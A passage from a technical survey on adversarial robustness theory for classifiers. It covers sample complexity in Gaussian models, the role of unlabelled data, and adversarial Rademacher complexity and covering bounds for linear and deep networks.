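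They also tested the thresholding idea by replacing the first layer of the MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, this layer alone gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to binary.

I think the thresholding result is more persuasive than the subset experiments, because the theory predicted both where thresholding would work and where it would not. The subset experiments show that adversarial training as people practised it in 2018 needed more data, but they can't show that every algorithm would. The Gaussian theorem does cover every algorithm, but only for its own distribution.

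### Sharper results for Gaussian data

The averaging rule is good enough to prove the $\sqrt{d}$ result, but it isn't the best robust classifier. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) worked out how well the best one performs and how fast a learner can approach that performance. Their analysis allows any noise covariance and any $\ell_p$ attack with $p \ge 1$.

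When every coordinate has unit noise and the class centre is $\mu$, the attacker's best strategy is to move the centre as close to zero as the budget allows, to $\mu - z$. The best robust classifier is the best standard classifier for the moved centres. Its error depends only on the moved centre's distance from zero, and Dan and colleagues call twice that distance the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, $r$.

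The best robust error therefore depends on how $\mu$ is spread over the coordinates. Suppose an $\ell_\infty$ attacker has a budget of $6/\sqrt{d}$. If $\mu$ has $6/\sqrt{d}$ in every coordinate, the attacker can move it to zero, and no classifier beats chance. If $\mu$ has the same length but only one nonzero coordinate, the attacker can barely move it when $d$ is large, and the best robust error is close to the clean error. Without an attacker, the best error is roughly one in a billion in both cases.

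Dan and colleagues gave an estimator whose excess robust risk is of order $e^{-r^2/8}\, r\, d/n$, and proved that no estimator can do better, up to lower-order terms. The averaging rule of Schmidt and colleagues does not reach this rate because it converges to the best *standard* classifier as data accumulate, so its excess robust risk generally does not fall to zero. In a 50-dimensional simulation with up to 12,800 examples, the averaging rule's excess robust risk levelled off while the new estimator's kept falling.

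Robust excess risk has the same $d/n$ rate as standard excess risk, and only the factor in front differs. For an $\ell_2$ attack with unit noise, robust excess risk is larger by a factor of about $\exp(\epsilon\|\mu\|_2 - \epsilon^2/2)$. This factor is a constant when $\epsilon\|\mu\|_2$ is small, and it can be polynomial or even exponential in $d$ when $\epsilon\|\mu\|_2$ is large.

The exponential case is less severe than it sounds because excess risk grows roughly in proportion to the lowest achievable error. With $\|\mu\|_2 = 3$ and $\epsilon = 1$, excess risk grows by a factor of about 12, while the lowest achievable error grows by a factor of 17, from 0.13% to 2.3%.

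These rates are consistent with the $\sqrt{d}$ result. They apply when $n$ is much larger than $d$, because the estimator has to learn the full covariance, whereas Schmidt and colleagues asked how many examples a learner needs to gain any robustness.

The $\sqrt{d}$ also appears for a different kind of learner. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a simplified transformer that reads labelled examples as part of its input and classifies a new point without changing its weights. Kumano adversarially pretrained it on many Gaussian tasks that share a mean and covariance but differ by a random rotation. To get within a fixed distance of the best achievable error on a new task, the transformer needs one example for clean inputs and on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ for attacked ones. Pretraining on other tasks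 does not remove the need for extra examples here, presumably because the random rotation hides the direction that matters for classification.

All of these results concern particular distributions. With no assumption about the distribution, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors. The results are compatible because the distribution-free guarantee covers the worst case, where learning a linear classifier takes on the order of $d$ examples even without an attacker. Standard learning in the Gaussian model needs unusually few examples.

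### Why unlabelled data can help

The extra examples do not all need labels. If an attack makes a classifier wrong on $x$, either the classifier was already wrong on $x$ or the attack changed its answer. Therefore

$$\tilde R(f) \;\le\; \Pr[f(x) \ne y] \;+\; \Pr[\exists\, x' \in B(x): f(x') \ne f(x)].$$

The last term measures stability and does not contain $y$, so a learner can estimate and reduce it with unlabelled inputs. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) based their analysis on this split in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. The inequality doesn't give the number of unlabelled inputs needed, so they also worked through the Gaussian model, where one labelled example and on the order of $d$ unlabelled ones are enough for 1% robust error at $\epsilon$ up to 1/2. Their method finds the direction in which the unlabelled points vary most, which is close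 to the line through $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The labelled example then determines which direction along that line is positive.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, needed only of order $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled points. They used self-training, in which a classifier trained on the few labelled examples guesses labels for the unlabelled points, and the averaging rule then uses those guesses. The proof requires only about 58% of the guesses to be right, because wrong guesses shrink the average without turning it away from $\theta$, and the noise fades as the points accumulate. The bound for self-training is 72 times the bound for labelled data (a constant of 288 instead of 4), but it depends on dimension in the same way. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also proves that unlabelled data match labelled data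 up to constant factors in a simple statistical setting.

This implies that removing the labels from extra training data should do little harm. Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN, which has a core set of about 73,000 images and about 531,000 easier extra ones. Under a PGD attack of radius 4/255, adversarial training on the core set reached 75.3% robust test accuracy. Adding the extra images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their labels raised it to 86.4%. So nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves. The result may not transfer to harder data, where the guessed labels would be worse.

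Self-training needs more unlabelled data when some of it is irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues showed that if only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled points come from the two classes and the rest are noise, self-training needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant points. When half the points are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant points and four times as many points in total.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, use the same Gaussian model to justify a training method that rewards consistent predictions. They also find that on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled points remove the difference between standard and robust learning. In practice, methods of this kind usually use altered copies of the labelled images as their "unlabelled" data, which the theorem does not cover because the copies are not independent draws from the distribution.

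### When more data widens a different gap

More data can also make an adversarially trained model fall further behind a standard one on clean test inputs. Chen and colleagues proved this for Gaussian data with a linear loss, $-y(w \cdot x)$, and weights between $-W$ and $W$. On a single coordinate, the standard learner sets its weight to $W$ or $-W$, matching the sign of the sample average of $yx$. The robust learner does the same only if the average is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value. Otherwise, with any nonzero weight, the attack would add more to the loss than the coordinate takes off, so the best weight is zero.

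The table shows this calculation for a true mean of 1, a noise level of 2 and $W = 1$. The score is the expected value of $y(w \cdot x)$ on clean test data, so higher is better.

| Training examples | Standard score | Robust score, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | Difference | Robust score, $\epsilon = 1.5$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
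| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The difference grows and then shrinks with the weak attacker, but keeps growing with the strong one. Chen and colleagues identified these two regimes, with the boundary where $\epsilon$ equals the true mean. Against the strong attacker, a small sample sometimes has an average above 1.5 by chance, and the learner keeps the coordinate. With more data, the average settles near the true mean of 1, so the learner drops the coordinate and loses the clean signal.

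Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied the clean loss of the robust model on its own. They report that more data always lower this loss when the attacker is weak and eventually raise it when the attacker is strong, and that in between, when $\epsilon$ is just below the true mean, the loss falls, rises and falls again as the training set grows (double descent).

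The result for the intermediate regime looks doubtful. Solving the robust problem as the paper states it gives the zero-weight rule above, and under that rule the clean score rises steadily with $n$ whenever $\epsilon$ is below the mean. Chen and colleagues' limit for the strong regime is twice what this rule produces, as if the learner reversed the weight instead of setting it to zero. The weak and strong regimes remain either way.

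Min and colleagues also built a two-dimensional example with the zero-one loss. At each position along a line, a positive point lies at height $\mu$ and a negative point at height $-\mu$, and the classifier separates them with a step function. At positions with no training data, the boundary stays at zero and the classifier gets both points right. To protect a positive training point from an attack of radius $\epsilon$, the boundary at that position has to drop to $\mu - \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is more than $2\mu$, the boundary falls below the negative point, which is then misclassified. As the training data cover more positions, more points are misclassified and clean test error climbs towards 50%.

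In both strong regimes, the attacker can erase or reverse the true difference between the classes, whereas a person can usually still recognise an attacked image. Standard and robust learning can also differ under milder conditions. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that for Gaussian classes of unequal frequency, no classifier minimizes both standard and robust risk, so even unlimited data would not produce a classifier that is optimal for both.

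The gap in clean scores is different from the robust generalization gap. In the last column of the table, the robust learner's weight is almost always zero after 100 examples. Its robust loss is then zero on both the training data and new data, so its robust generalization gap has closed, even though its clean score is as far behind the standard learner's as it will ever be.

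## How do adversarial perturbations change the complexity of linear classifiers?

The Gaussian results show that robust learning can need more data for one particular distribution. Rademacher complexity allows a comparison on any data set by measuring how much better a class of classifiers can match random signs once the attack is allowed. The comparison is easiest for linear classifiers because, as the earlier example showed, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $\epsilon$ lowers the margin of every example by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$.

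Yin and colleagues used this to compare the two complexities. Their class $F$ holds the classifiers $w \cdot x$ whose weights have $\ell_p$ norm at most $W$, and $\tilde F$ holds the corresponding worst-case margins. Let $q$ satisfy $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so that $q = 2$ when $p = 2$ and $q$ is infinite when $p = 1$. For some constant $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak{R}_S(F),\; c\,\epsilon W \frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\} \;\le\; \mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde F) \;\le\; \mathfrak{R}_S(F) + \epsilon W \frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

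The loss function connects $\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde F)$ to the robust generalization gap. If the loss is a decreasing function of the margin, with slope at most $L$ in magnitude, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most $L$ times $\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde F)$.

### Where the dimension comes from

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, gave a shorter proof than the original. Putting the worst-case margin into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives

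$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde F) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{\|w\|_p \le W} \big[\, w \cdot u - \epsilon v \|w\|_1 \big], \qquad u = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i y_i x_i, \quad v = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i .$$

The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so we can bound the sum by maximizing each term separately. The first term gives $\mathfrak{R}_S(F)$, since $\sigma_i y_i$ is also a random sign.

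The second term, $-\epsilon v\|w\|_1$, depends on the data only through the number of examples. When $v$ is positive, the term is largest at $w = 0$, where it equals zero. When $v$ is negative, it is largest when $\|w\|_1$ reaches its limit $M$, where it equals $\epsilon |v| M$. Both cases are equally likely, so the average maximum is $\frac12 \epsilon M\, \mathbb{E}|v|$, which is at most $\epsilon M/(2\sqrt n)$.

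The dimension enters through $M$. For a fixed $\ell_p$ norm $W$, the $\ell_1$ norm is largest when all $d$ weights have the same size, $W d^{-1/p}$, so $M = W d^{1 - 1/p} = W d^{1/q}$. In four dimensions, for example, $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(\frac12,\frac12,\frac12,\frac12)$ both have $\ell_2$ norm 1, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 1 and 2. When $p = 1$, the constraint limits the $\ell_1$ norm directly, so $M = W$ in any dimension.

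The extra term is therefore at most $\epsilon W d^{1/q}/(2\sqrt n)$, half of the original figure.

For the lower bound, we can flip all the random signs and replace $w$ by $-w$. This leaves the distribution of the signs and the class unchanged, and turns $-\epsilon v\|w\|_1$ into $+\epsilon v\|w\|_1$. Averaging the two versions cancels this term and gives $\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde F) \ge \mathfrak{R}_S(F)$. A similar average cancels $w \cdot u$ instead and gives $\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde F) \ge \epsilon W d^{1/q}/(2\sqrt{2n})$.

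The original proof of the lower bound wrongly assumes that the best $w_j$ always has the same sign as $u_j$. When $\epsilon v$ is larger than $|u_j|$, the best $w_j$ is zero. For example, in one dimension with $W = 1$, $u = 0.1$ and $\epsilon v = 1$, the true maximum is 0, but the formula in the proof gives 0.9. The theorem still holds because Awasthi and colleagues proved it without that formula.

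### The extra term on CIFAR-sized images

Take $d = 3072$, $n = 50{,}000$, $\epsilon = 8/255$ and weights with $\ell_2$ norm at most 1. The extra term of Yin and colleagues is

$$\frac{8}{255} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{3072}}{\sqrt{50{,}000}} \approx 0.008,$$

or about 0.004 with the sharper constant. For $p = 2$, the standard term is at most the root-mean-square length of the images divided by $\sqrt n$. If pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, the length is about $0.5\sqrt{3072} \approx 27.7$, and the standard term is at most 0.12.

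So the attack adds about 6% to the estimate with the original constant and 3% with the sharper one. Both the standard term and the extra term contain $\sqrt{d/n}$, and dividing the extra term by the standard one leaves $\epsilon$ over the root-mean-square pixel value. The extra term does have an "unavoidable dimension dependence", but the standard term grows just as fast with $d$ when pixel values stay the same size.

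This is far too little to explain the gaps in experiments. The adversarially trained VGG-19 described earlier had a robust gap 48 points wider than the clean gap of the ordinary network. VGG-19 is nonlinear, but suppose a linear classifier showed the same difference. If its loss falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to $\gamma$, the extra term adds at most $0.008\,W/\gamma$ to the bound on the gap. For this term to reach 0.48, $W/\gamma$ would have to be about 60. The standard term would then be about 15, far above the largest possible gap of 1.

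MNIST is an even worse fit. Its pixels have a root-mean-square value of about 0.33, and the usual attack radius is 0.3, so the extra term (with the original constant) is about 90% of the standard term. Yet the robust gap is small on MNIST and large on CIFAR-10.

An attack can matter more by increasing the size of the weights a learner needs. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and weights of $\ell_2$ norm 1 spread evenly over the pixels, the attack reduces every margin by about 1.74. A clean margin of 2 falls to 0.26, and the learner would have to make the weights almost eight times larger to get back to 2, which would multiply both terms by the same factor. The theorem holds $W$ fixed, so it doesn't capture this effect.

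The extra term dominates when $\epsilon$ is larger than the root-mean-square value of a coordinate. If the data are sparse, this can happen even when the attacker cannot erase the input. Suppose each input has 3,072 coordinates, three equal to 0.5 and the rest zero. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the extra term is twice the standard one, even though the attacker can barely change the three coordinates that carry the information.

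Yin and colleagues also bound the robust risk of linear classifiers with many classes. The attack again adds a term with $d^{1/q}$ to the bound, and for ten classes with 5,000 images each, this term is also 6% of the standard term. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not show that the extra term is necessary.

### What an $\ell_1$ constraint buys

With $p = 1$ and $W = 1$, the extra term on CIFAR-sized images shrinks from 0.008 to 0.00014. The standard term also has a much smaller bound, which Awasthi and colleagues give as $W\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$ times the root-mean-square value of the largest coordinate. This product is about 0.009 here.

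But $W = 1$ allows different classifiers in each norm. The evenly spread weights with $\ell_2$ norm 1 have an $\ell_1$ norm of 55.4, so an $\ell_1$ class that includes them needs $W = 55.4$. Its extra term is then 0.008, the same as with the $\ell_2$ constraint, while its standard term is 0.52, about four times as large. For a classifier that uses a single pixel, the two norms are equal and the $\ell_1$ class gives the much better bound. An $\ell_1$ constraint therefore helps when some classifier with few large weights does well under attack. If every good classifier has to combine thousands of pixels, $W$ must be large, and the bound depends on the dimension again.

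### Other attack norms

Awasthi and colleagues extended the theorem to attacks with any $\ell_r$ norm. An attack of radius $\epsilon$ then lowers every margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$, where $1/r + 1/r^* = 1$, and the rest of the proof goes through with this norm in place of the $\ell_1$ norm. The extra term is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\big(d^{\,1 - 1/r - 1/p},\, 1\big),$$

and the lower bound matches it up to a factor of $\sqrt 2$. The table shows the factor that depends on the dimension.

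| Attack norm | Weights limited in $\ell_1$ | Weights limited in $\ell_2$ | Weights limited in $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt d$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | $\sqrt d$ | $d$ |

The factor is 1 whenever $1/r + 1/p \ge 1$. Awasthi and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty on the weights to suit the attack, which for an $\ell_\infty$ attack means an $\ell_1$ penalty. For an $\ell_2$ attack, an ordinary $\ell_2$ penalty is enough. With a radius of 128/255 on CIFAR-sized images and $W = 1$, the extra term is then about 0.001, or 1% of the standard term.

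### The VC dimension of halfspaces does not grow

A halfspace is a linear classifier with an offset, which labels $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of labelled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong. For halfspaces in $d$ dimensions, it is $d + 1$ without an attacker. Under attack, a classifier is right on an example only if it is right everywhere in the perturbation set. Yin and colleagues point out that Cullina and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that the attack does not raise the VC dimension of halfspaces.

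Let $z_i = (y_i x_i, y_i)$, and let $s_i = w \cdot (y_i x_i) + b\,y_i$ be the clean margin, so the halfspace classifies example $i$ correctly under attack when $s_i > \epsilon\|w\|_1$. The vectors $z_i$ have only $d + 1$ coordinates, so for any $d + 2$ labelled examples there are numbers $a_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_i a_i z_i = 0$. Flipping all their signs if necessary, we can assume $\sum_i a_i \ge 0$, which means at least one $a_i$ is positive.

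Suppose some halfspace is right on exactly the examples with positive $a_i$. Then every product $a_i(s_i - \epsilon\|w\|_1)$ is at least zero, and is positive when $a_i$ is positive, so the sum is positive. But $\sum_i a_i s_i = 0$, so the same sum equals $-\epsilon\|w\|_1 \sum_i a_i$, which is at most zero. No halfspace can therefore produce this pattern, so the VC dimension is at most $d + 1$. It is also at least $d + 1$, because $d + 1$ examples that realize every pattern without an attacker still do so once they are far enough apart.

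The two findings are compatible because Rademacher complexity and VC dimension measure different things. For a given $w$, the attack lowers every margin by the same amount. The Rademacher complexity of the margins depends on their size. If most of the random signs are negative, the class can match them better by lowering every margin, and large $\ell_1$ norms let it lower them a long way. The VC dimension depends only on which examples are classified correctly, and the argument above still shows that the class cannot shatter $d+2$ examples when the margins shift together.

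Yin and colleagues object that the VC result does not explain why robust generalization is hard in practice. They are right, but their own theorem also explains little of the difficulty for image-like data. The VC dimension describes the worst case over all distributions, and the resulting bound on the generalization gap is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ with or without an attacker. This is consistent with the Gaussian results, where standard learning needs far fewer examples than in the worst case.

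### Two experiments on input dimension

Yin and colleagues tested the theorem with linear classifiers on MNIST. They trained on only 1,000 randomly chosen images to make the gap easy to see, repeated each run ten times with new images, and computed the worst perturbation exactly. In the first experiment they added an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, and the gap shrank as the penalty grew. A four-layer network trained on all of MNIST against PGD showed the same pattern. They plotted the gap but not the robust test error, so a smaller gap could mean better classifiers or just a worse fit to the training images. Rice and colleagues did report the robust test error on CIFAR-10, where an $\ell_1$ penalty did worse than early stopping.

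The second experiment varied the input dimension with no penalty. MNIST images have 784 pixels. The 3,136-pixel version replaces each pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$, and the 196-pixel version merges each block of four pixels into one whose value is the square root of the sum of their squares. Both changes preserve each image's $\ell_2$ length. The gap grew with the dimension, as the theorem predicts.

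Because the pixels of the enlarged images are half as bright, the same $\epsilon$ is a stronger attack on them. The best linear classifier gives equal weights to the four identical copies of each pixel, so the enlarged problem at radius $\epsilon$ is exactly the original problem at radius $2\epsilon$. The larger gap at 3,136 pixels is therefore the gap that the original images would have under an attack twice as strong. If the pixels had been copied at full brightness, the enlarged problem would have been the original one at the same radius, and the extra dimensions would have made no difference.

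In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) reports the opposite result for a convolutional network, which had a larger gap between training and test accuracy with 196 pixels than with 3,136. Chu also trained on 1,000 MNIST images with ten runs per setting, using 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels per image. The attacks took a single gradient step under the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm.

| | Yin and colleagues | Chu |
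|---|---|---|
| Model | Linear, ten classes | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers |
| Attack | Exact worst case, $\ell_\infty$ | One gradient step, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ |
| Resizing | Keeps the $\ell_2$ length of each image | Not described |
| Larger gap | More pixels | Fewer pixels |

The missing detail about resizing matters because ordinary resizing keeps the brightness of the pixels, so enlarging an image from 196 to 3,136 pixels makes its $\ell_2$ length about four times larger and its $\ell_1$ length about sixteen times larger. At a fixed radius, the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks would be much weaker on the large images, which alone could produce a smaller gap. Shrinking an image to 14 by 14 pixels also removes detail that may be needed to classify test images. A convolutional network reuses the same small filters across the image, so its number of weights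 does not grow with the input as a linear classifier's does.

Chu takes the result to support a different measure, concave complexity, which limits how much the loss can change when the data move by a given distance. An attack does not change the concave complexity of a linear classifier's margins, because it shifts every margin by the same amount and the shift cancels when two inputs are compared. The resulting bound on the gap depends on the distance between the training sample and the true distribution, which Chu puts at order $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ examples. For 1,000 images, this is 0.965 at 196 pixels and 0.998 at 3,136. Apart from unknown constants, the bound hardly depends on the dimension and is slightly larger for the larger images, so it does not predict the result of the experiment. More data barely improves the bound, since halving the distance at 784 pixels would take $2^{784}$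 times as many images.

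## What do complexity bounds say about deep networks?

Adversarial Rademacher complexity is easy to calculate for linear classifiers because there is an exact formula for the worst perturbation. Deep networks have no such formula, because the worst point in a perturbation set depends on the weights of every layer at once. Yin and colleagues and, separately, Khim and Loh introduced adversarial Rademacher complexity in 2018, but both teams left open how to bound it for deep networks. Xiao and colleagues gave a bound in their 2026 paper.

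### Why layer-by-layer proofs break

Without an attacker, theorists often bound a network's complexity by peeling off one layer at a time. The first $l-1$ layers of an $l$-layer network turn each training image into a list of numbers called features. Once those layers are fixed, so are the features, and the last layer is just a linear map applied to them. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the complexity of the $l$-layer class is then at most $2M_l$ times that of the $(l-1)$-layer class. Here $M_l$ limits the Frobenius norm of the last weight matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Repeating the step for every layer gives a bound of order

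$$\frac{B\,2^l \prod_{j=1}^l M_j}{\sqrt n}$$

for $n$ training inputs of length at most $B$. With 19 layers, $2^l$ is about 524,000. A later proof by Golowich and colleagues replaced it with $\sqrt l$, which is about 4.4.

The peeling step fails under attack because the features that reach the last layer now depend on that layer's weights, so they are not fixed when the proof reaches it. Suppose a network's first layer passes its input on unchanged and its last layer multiplies it by $w$. The input is $x = 1$, and the attacker can move it anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 to make the output as low as possible. If $w = 1$, the attacker chooses 0.5, and if $w = -1$, the attacker chooses 1.5. The last layer therefore receives a different feature in each case, even though the first layer is the same.

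The proof also needs to compare the $l$-layer class with the $(l-1)$-layer class on the same inputs. Under attack, the worst inputs for the shorter and full networks generally differ, so the two complexities are computed on different samples.

Lower bounds are easier to prove, because it is enough to find a simple subclass that is already complex. A network whose layers each pass on a single number is in effect a linear classifier, so a network class is at least as complex as the linear class it contains. Yin and colleagues proved that under an $\ell_\infty$ attack the complexity of a network class is at least a constant times $\epsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ times the product of the layer norms. The $\sqrt d$ factor in the linear theorem therefore applies to deep networks too. As in the linear case, the part of the complexity that does not depend on the attack also grows with $\sqrt d$ if pixel brightness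 stays the same as $d$ increases.

### Two-layer networks and surrogate losses

One early approach was to study networks small enough that the worst input can be calculated. Awasthi and colleagues did this for two-layer networks and got a bound of order $(B+\epsilon)\sqrt{h_1 d}\,\sqrt{\log n}\,M_1M_2/\sqrt n$, where $h_1$ is the number of hidden units. Nobody has a usable formula for the worst input to a network with more layers.

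The other approach replaced the robust loss with a surrogate, a similar loss without the maximum over the perturbation set. Xiao and colleagues review three surrogates. Khim and Loh transformed the network into a different function whose ordinary loss is never below the robust loss of the original. Yin and colleagues used a relaxation from convex optimization for two-layer networks. Gao and Wang used the loss at the point that the one-step FGSM attack finds.

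A bound on the complexity of a surrogate controls the gap between the surrogate's own training and test values, which can be very different from the robust generalization gap. Take a surrogate that is never below the robust loss, and write $\hat R_n(f)$ for its average on the training set. With high probability, up to a small confidence term,

$$\tilde R(f) - \tilde R_n(f) \;\le\; \big[\hat R_n(f) - \tilde R_n(f)\big] + \text{(complexity of the surrogate)}.$$

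The bracket is the amount by which the surrogate overstates the robust loss on the training images. Suppose a network fits all its attacked training images, so its robust training loss is zero, but its surrogate loss on the same images is 0.8. The inequality then allows a gap of 0.8 even with unlimited data. It is still useful when the surrogate training loss is small, because low surrogate training loss and low complexity together imply low robust test error.

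The FGSM loss can instead be too low, because a one-step attack can miss the worst point. A network could have the same FGSM error on training and test images while a stronger attack finds many more bad points around the test images, so a bound on the FGSM gap does not bound the gap under the stronger attack. Gao and Wang's bound also requires the norm of the loss gradient to be at least some $\kappa > 0$ at every input. The bound has $\kappa$ in the denominator, so it becomes infinite if the loss is flat at any input.

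### One input for two networks

Xiao and colleagues keep the true robust loss without needing to know the worst input. They use a cover, which is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within distance $\zeta$ of some member of the set. A class that needs only a small cover has low Rademacher complexity. Building a cover requires showing that two networks with similar weights have similar robust losses. This is difficult because the attacker chooses a different point against each network, and similar weights only imply similar outputs at the *same* point.

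Their lemma supplies a common point. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the losses of two networks as functions of the input, and let $\tilde h_1(x)$ and $\tilde h_2(x)$ be their largest values on the perturbation set $B(x)$. Then some $\bar x$ in $B(x)$ satisfies

$$|\tilde h_1(x) - \tilde h_2(x)| \le |h_1(\bar x) - h_2(\bar x)|.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $x_1$ be the worst point for the first network and $x_2$ the worst point for the second, and suppose $h_1(x_1) \ge h_2(x_2)$. Since $x_2$ is the worst point for the second network, $h_2(x_1) \le h_2(x_2)$. Therefore

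$$0 \le h_1(x_1) - h_2(x_2) \le h_1(x_1) - h_2(x_1),$$

and $\bar x = x_1$ works. If $h_2(x_2)$ is the larger one, the same argument gives $\bar x = x_2$. Xiao and colleagues call $\bar x$ the intermediate adversarial example.

The choice between the two points matters. In the tiny network above, the worst-case output is 0.5 with $w = 1$ and $-1.5$ with $w = -1$, so the worst cases differ by 2. At the input 1.5, the worst one for $w = -1$, the two outputs are 1.5 and $-1.5$. They differ by 3, which is at least 2, as the lemma requires. At the input 0.5, they differ by only 1, which is too small.

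For this one-dimensional linear class, with $|w| \le M$ and $|x| \le B$, the lemma gives a cover. Since $|\bar x|$ is at most $B + \epsilon$, two weights that differ by $\zeta/(B+\epsilon)$ have worst-case outputs within $\zeta$ of each other. A grid of about $M(B+\epsilon)/\zeta$ weights is then enough. With $M = B = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, that is 10 grid points without an attacker and 11 (10.3 rounded up) at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

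### Covering the weights

Deep networks need one more change to the usual proof. Bartlett and colleagues' standard covering argument for networks works upwards through the layers and covers the possible outputs of each layer on a fixed sample. It runs into the same problem as peeling, because the inputs to each layer now depend on the layers above. Xiao and colleagues cover the weight matrices instead, since that cover does not depend on the inputs.

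They make a finite list of matrices for each layer so that every allowed matrix $W_j$ is within $\delta_j$ of one on the list. To compare a network with its nearest listed neighbour, they use the lemma to pick a single input $\bar x$ and then swap the layers one at a time. Swapping layer $j$ changes the output at $\bar x$ by at most

$$\delta_j \,(B+\epsilon) \prod_{k \ne j} M_k,$$

because the other layers can magnify the change by at most their norms. Adding up the $l$ swaps bounds the difference between the two robust losses.

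The price is the length of the lists. Covering the $h_j \times h_{j-1}$ matrices of norm at most $M_j$ takes at most $(3M_j/\delta_j)^{h_j h_{j-1}}$ matrices. For a 2-by-2 matrix with $M_j = 1$ and $\delta_j = 0.1$, this is $30^4 = 810{,}000$. Only the logarithm enters the final bound, but the logarithm is proportional to the number of weights. A standard formula called Dudley's integral then turns the size of the cover into a bound on the complexity:

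$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\tilde H) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(B+\epsilon)\,h\sqrt{l \log l}\;\prod_{j=1}^{l} M_j}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Here $h$ is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer. A network with $l$ layers has at most $l h^2$ weights, and the square root of that number is the $h\sqrt l$ in the bound. If a network has more weights than training images, the bound is above 1 even when the norms and input sizes are all about 1. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it allows every possible gap, because the zero-one loss lies between 0 and 1.

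### Conditions and the lower bound

The theorem covers fully connected networks with two classes. Xiao and colleagues also prove a version for many classes and say that the bounds extend to convolutional networks. The activation and the loss must both have slope at most 1, and the activation must be zero at zero. ReLU meets both conditions on the activation. The short form above holds for $\ell_p$ attacks with $p \le 2$. For larger $p$, the bound gains a factor of $d^{1/2 - 1/p}$, which is $\sqrt d$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

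The $\sqrt d$ mostly reflects how the theorem measures inputs. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $B$ is the largest pixel value, which is 1, and an image whose pixels are all 1 has $\ell_2$ length $\sqrt d$. On CIFAR-sized images, the factor $\sqrt d\,(B+\epsilon)$ is 55.4 without an attack and 57.2 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, so the attack raises the bound by about 3%.

A second version of the theorem limits the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any row of each matrix and has no factor of $\sqrt d$ for any attack. But these row norms are larger than the Frobenius norms, and the difference compounds over the layers. For a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, the product of the Frobenius norms was at most around $10^{15}$ and the product of the row norms was at least around $10^{21}$. The second version therefore removes a factor of $\sqrt d \approx 55$ but increases the product of norms by a factor of at least about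 a million.

For two layers, the bound improves on that of Awasthi and colleagues by removing $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is about 3.3 for 50,000 images. For deeper networks, Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

$$\frac{(B+\epsilon)\prod_j M_j}{\sqrt n}$$

for a particular activation and data set, using a network that is really a linear classifier. The upper and lower bounds differ by the factor $h\sqrt{l \log l}$, so the true effect of depth and width remains open. With 19 layers and $h = 3072$, that factor is about 23,000.

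Later covering arguments reduce the dependence on width and dimension to a logarithm. They use covers in which each network is close to its neighbour in the cover at every point the attacker could choose. This makes the robust bound about as good as the best covering bounds for ordinary training. This approach cannot remove the product of the norms, which also appears in the lower bound.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

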